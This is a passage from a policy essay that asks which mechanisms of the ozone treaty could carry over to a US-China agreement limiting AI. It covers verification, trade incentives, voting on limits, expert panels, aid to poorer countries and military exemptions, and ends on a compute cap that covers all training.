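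A sceptic can reply that the two governments could make these promises because neither had to give up its lead. The Geneva talks stopped after one round, and the next US administration had to start again. Communication channels with China have also failed when Washington most wanted them. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

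A communication channel can be useful even if, as the sceptic says, neither side gives up its lead to create it. Preventing a single misunderstanding between nuclear powers would justify the effort, even if the channel never led to a limit on AI. But these agreements are weak evidence that limits are coming. The theory of relative gains would predict that rivals agree first on things that leave their relative power unchanged, and the United States and China have not yet gone beyond that.

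Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text on military AI would show that China accepts the rule Bessent described. It would be stronger evidence of trust if either government alerted the other to an accident the other had not noticed, because it would be sharing information it could have kept secret.

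## Which parts of the ozone treaty depend on the absence of strategic value

If Washington and Beijing went beyond dialogues and warning channels, they would need rules for setting a limit, checking it and bringing other countries in. The ozone treaty combines several separate mechanisms, and some relied much more than others on CFCs giving no state a strategic advantage. The sixth step of the argument, that the two countries could not take their rules from the ozone treaty, may therefore apply more strongly to some of these mechanisms than to others.

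| Device | Why it worked for ozone | What changes for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported data | Cheating did slow harm to everyone and showed up in the air | A hidden training run could help one rival quickly |
| Trade restrictions | Outsiders could regain access by accepting the limits | The goods a new member received could strengthen a rival |
| Schedules tightened by vote | Losing a vote cost money | Losing a vote could cost a state its lead |
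| Expert panels | Experts could share their findings with every government | Companies and governments keep their newest findings secret |
| Fund and grace period | One country's delay endangered no other | Ten extra years would give a rival a head start |
| Military exemptions | The amounts were small and threatened nobody | An exemption could cover what rivals most want to limit |

### Self-reported data and the hidden CFC-11

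Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), each government tells the secretariat every year how much of each chemical its country made, imported, exported and destroyed. Nobody routinely inspects the factories. The Stimson Center explains that governments also report their own failures to comply, and that a committee of ten parties reviews those failures. The main penalty is the embarrassment of being named. UN agencies and the World Bank, which help countries convert their factories, can confirm some of the figures.

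This system missed a large violation. All countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily. Instead, the decline slowed from 0.8 percent a year in 2002–12 to 0.5 percent a year in 2014–18. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives an early estimate that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–16 than in 2002–12, a rise of roughly a quarter. Scientists first reported the rise in 2018, five years after it began.

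Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped to find the source. They measure CFC-11 many times a day, and the wind carries pollution to them from the mainland. Rigby, Park and colleagues combined these readings with computer models of the atmosphere in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11. Other regions had too few stations to show where the rest of the global increase came from.

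Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. By 2019 global emissions had returned to their earlier level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions will delay the ozone layer's recovery by five to sixteen months worldwide and by up to about three years over Antarctica. The drop seems to have lasted, since *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports falling emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11.

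The ozone treaty could survive this failure because the harm was small and slow and threatened no country's security. Scientists could also check the official figures by measuring the atmosphere, without anyone's permission.

AI has no equivalent of that check. A satellite can see a data centre's heat, but the heat does not reveal what the chips are computing. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a country that secretly broke a pause would catch up with the leader in a year, so a check that took five years would come too late. The CFC-11 makers were breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government could stop them once it knew. If a large training run were hidden in China, Americans would suspect that the government itself was responsible.

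Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification because of AI's potential strategic value. Their clearest warning comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on self-reporting, so it took defectors to expose the secret Soviet programme.

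Self-reporting could still be a first step. Under the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), governments would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and inspectors would check those sites and look for undeclared ones. Honest reports would save inspectors a lot of searching. If they found a large data centre missing from the list, that would be evidence of cheating even if they didn't know what its chips were doing.

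### Trade restrictions that outsiders could escape

The ozone treaty required its members to restrict imports from non-members and, in 1993, to stop exporting the original controlled chemicals to them. These restrictions were meant to change how non-members behaved. But UNEP's *Article 4* lets members trade with a country that has not joined if they find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied the data to show it.

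American chip controls are meant to hold China back, and China could not get them lifted by accepting a limit on AI. Some proposals would turn such controls into an incentive to join an agreement. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which a group of states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and together deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar idea from Belfield, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

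Denying goods to outsiders works whether or not the goods have strategic value, but rewarding new members with access is harder when the goods are strategic. A country that joined the ozone treaty gained access to chemicals that posed no military threat. If China joined an AI agreement and could then buy the best American chips, it would gain the computing power that the US government fears.

The danger would be greatest if China later left. A member of the Montreal Protocol may withdraw with a year's notice once it has been bound by the main limits for four years. A country that left an AI agreement on similar terms would keep the chips it had bought as a member. Suppliers could reduce this risk by renting China computing power in other countries instead of selling it chips, but China would then depend on foreign data centres that their owners could switch off.

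The same offer would be less risky for a country with little prospect of rivalling the United States. Trade restrictions might therefore persuade many smaller countries to join without persuading China. Hatz also notes a complaint familiar from nuclear policy, that a club of advanced states can deepen the divide between them and other countries.

### Limits that can bind a country against its will

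The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, provided they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it.

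Suppose 100 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote. A tighter limit could pass with 74 developing and 26 industrialised countries in favour, even if the largest producers were among the other 24 industrialised countries. The rule originally required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave big consumers more weight. UNEP records that the London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with a requirement for a majority in each of the two groups.

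Governments accepted a real risk of being outvoted. They could do so because the worst likely result was a higher bill for refrigeration or an awkward deadline for industry. They also kept some control, because adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

A limit on AI would need regular tightening even more than the ozone limits did, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Yet the United States is unlikely to let other countries vote on how powerful its AI may be, and China is just as unlikely to accept a decision that it thinks preserves an American lead. If only these two countries belonged to the agreement, either could block a change.

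Security agreements often require consensus, which protects each member but makes the rules hard to update. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. In Miotti's draft, governments would review the AI limit at least once a year, and a new international agency would eventually adjust it. An agency might act faster than a conference, but the leading powers would have to trust it with a decision about their own strength.

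The two governments could instead agree in advance how fast to tighten the cap. If the computing power needed for a given result were halving every nine months, the cap could halve at the same rate. A limit that began at 100 units would fall to 50 after nine months and about 6 after three years, unless both governments agreed to stop it. This would resemble the automatic cuts that Reagan chose in 1987. But nobody knows how quickly methods will improve, and a country whose companies were better at saving computing power would gain from a steeper schedule. The two governments would therefore probably argue about the rate before they signed.

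### What a panel of experts could still do

The parties to the ozone treaty must review its controls at least every four years. Before each review, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, the next scientific report is due at the end of 2026, and its four chairs come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda. The Stimson Center says the experts present options without recommending policy, and do not represent governments or companies. The technology panel recruited people from industry because journals had not yet covered the newest substitutes.

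A panel on AI could study accidents, public models and published safety research without giving either country an advantage. It could also help governments agree on how large a danger is before they negotiate a response. The Stimson Center proposes similar panels to estimate the wider harm from cyberattacks.

The newest information would be much harder to get. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have restricted access to the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found. A panel with American and Chinese members could not have examined the discoveries without giving each government a chance to learn the methods. Hatz, citing research by Ding, reports a similar problem in nuclear safety, where sharing the more complex technologies took a great deal of trust because each side might reveal sensitive information.

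The panel would also need independent members. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) argues that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than government nuclear scientists were. A report every four years would also be of little use, because leading AI companies release several models a year.

Strategic value therefore limits what a panel could learn, but the panel could still be useful. Giving it power over the limit would be harder. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when a limit on training can be relaxed, but warns that governments might be more or less cautious than the council and so might see its power as a loss of sovereignty. One alternative is to ask the council only whether researchers have solved particular safety problems agreed beforehand, much as mathematicians judge whether someone has solved a prize problem.

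### Paying poorer countries and giving them more time

The ozone treaty let a developing country delay compliance by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person, provided it stayed under that ceiling during the delay. For a country of a billion people, the ceiling would be 300,000 tonnes a year, so the concession was large.

The treaty's fund pays the extra cost of complying. If new equipment for a refrigerator factory would cost $1 million with CFCs and $4 million without them, the fund could pay the $3 million difference. Richer members must also help developing countries get the best substitutes on fair terms. If the help is inadequate, a developing country can report that it is unable to comply, and the treaty's non-compliance procedure pauses while the parties consider what to do.

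Arms control can use money and technology in a similar way. Wasil and colleagues note that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both help members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. An AI fund could pay for poorer countries to use existing models in hospitals or schools, which probably wouldn't alarm the American or Chinese governments much. Paying for large data centres would alarm them more, because the owners might later use them to train a powerful model.

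A grace period for a rival makes even less sense. The ozone treaty entitled China to extra time, but ten more years of unlimited AI development could put China well ahead of a United States that had stopped. American politicians are also unlikely to accept special terms for China. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, they were angry that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, did not require China to cut its emissions. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

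### Which precedent to follow

Some writers on AI agreements start from arms control. Wasil and colleagues chose only security agreements for their case studies, and Miotti drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Arms control is a better guide than the ozone treaty to checking whether a rival is cheating. But it offers little alternative to the ozone treaty's methods for bringing in smaller countries or keeping governments informed, because successful arms control uses some of the same methods.

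Others would keep parts of the ozone model. The Stimson Center recommends the ozone treaty's expert panels, flexibility and incentives for cyberspace, though it acknowledges that ozone loss was one well-defined danger, while cyberspace presents many dangers. Finke borrows from the Vienna Convention, under which governments agreed to study ozone before they knew which limits they wanted. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to follow the same order, so they should limit training at once and decide later when to relax the limit.

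A third group doubts that the ozone treaty is much of a guide to other problems. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls that experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". Dlal, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers ozone an exceptionally easy problem because few factories made the chemicals and companies could readily switch to substitutes. A commenter replied that only a handful of companies make the leading AI models too. That would help governments find the companies to regulate, but would not give them a substitute for advanced AI.

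McNamara reports that some experts have the same doubt about nuclear precedents, which they consider a distraction from what is new about AI, though he finds some of the precedents useful. Hatz argues that comparing two very different technologies can still be valuable, because we learn something by finding out why a policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the ozone treaty, but not to copy all of it. Borrowing only some of its mechanisms is more promising, and the hardest problem for that approach is how to treat armed forces.

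### A limit on training that leaves military use alone

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, but exempted military use. Generals might prefer this to a ban on military AI, and each government could tell its public that it had given up no weapons. Whether the agreement would achieve anything depends on whether "military use" includes training new models for the armed forces.

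If an AI treaty exempted military use, the armed forces could have models of any size. Many national laws already leave defence out. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions elsewhere. Defence often has its own rules, but governments keep many of them secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule exists. Such exclusions may suit a law that protects the public from unsafe products, but in a treaty between rivals they would leave out the AI that each side fears most.

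The limit on civilian AI would soon lose much of its effect too. Armed forces increasingly rely on civilian data centres, models and researchers, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). A company that was not allowed to train a large civilian model could train it under a military contract. The model could then also do civilian work, and inspectors would struggle to make sure it didn't. If inspectors discovered a very large training run, the government could say it was for the army.

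*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* recommends that institutions keep their civilian and military models, computers, staff and funding apart. This would make an exemption easier to police, and could protect civilian data centres in wartime, because international law allows attacks on civilian property that makes an effective contribution to military action. But even complete separation would leave both armies free to race each other in developing military AI. The Pentagon, which wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release, would also have to give up much of what makes civilian AI useful to it.

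The parties to the ozone treaty approved exemptions for particular amounts and purposes instead of granting an open-ended one. This approach would not work well for AI. Poland's torpedo workshops used up the solvent the parties allowed them and then had to ask for more, but an army allowed to train one very large model could copy it and run it for years. The army would also have to explain in its application why it needed the model, which might tell a rival a lot about its plans. An explanation too vague to reveal those plans would give the rival little reason to approve the application.

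An agreement is more likely to achieve something if its cap covers all training and the armed forces can freely use any model below it. Miotti's draft has such a cap, which would apply to both civilian and military systems and start at 10²⁴ calculations for developing a model. The draft would also ban possessing or using any model above the cap, so a government might have to give up systems it already had. A version closer to the ozone treaty would restrict new training but let armies keep their existing models, as they kept their halon.

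Inspectors would then not have to tell military models from civilian ones. The United States could keep using Maven with the models it already had. Many narrow military systems, such as those that recognise vehicles in photographs, would probably fall below the cap and need no exemption.

This arrangement would still be a form of arms control, because both armies would give up the more powerful models they expected to have later. It would also preserve any lead that one side's existing models gave it. Unequal stocks of halon hardly affected the balance of power, but China might refuse a deal that let the United States keep better AI while both stopped training larger models. The United States would want to know that China had stopped. Borrowing the ozone treaty's distinction between production and use would make inspection easier, but it would not persuade either government to accept inspectors.
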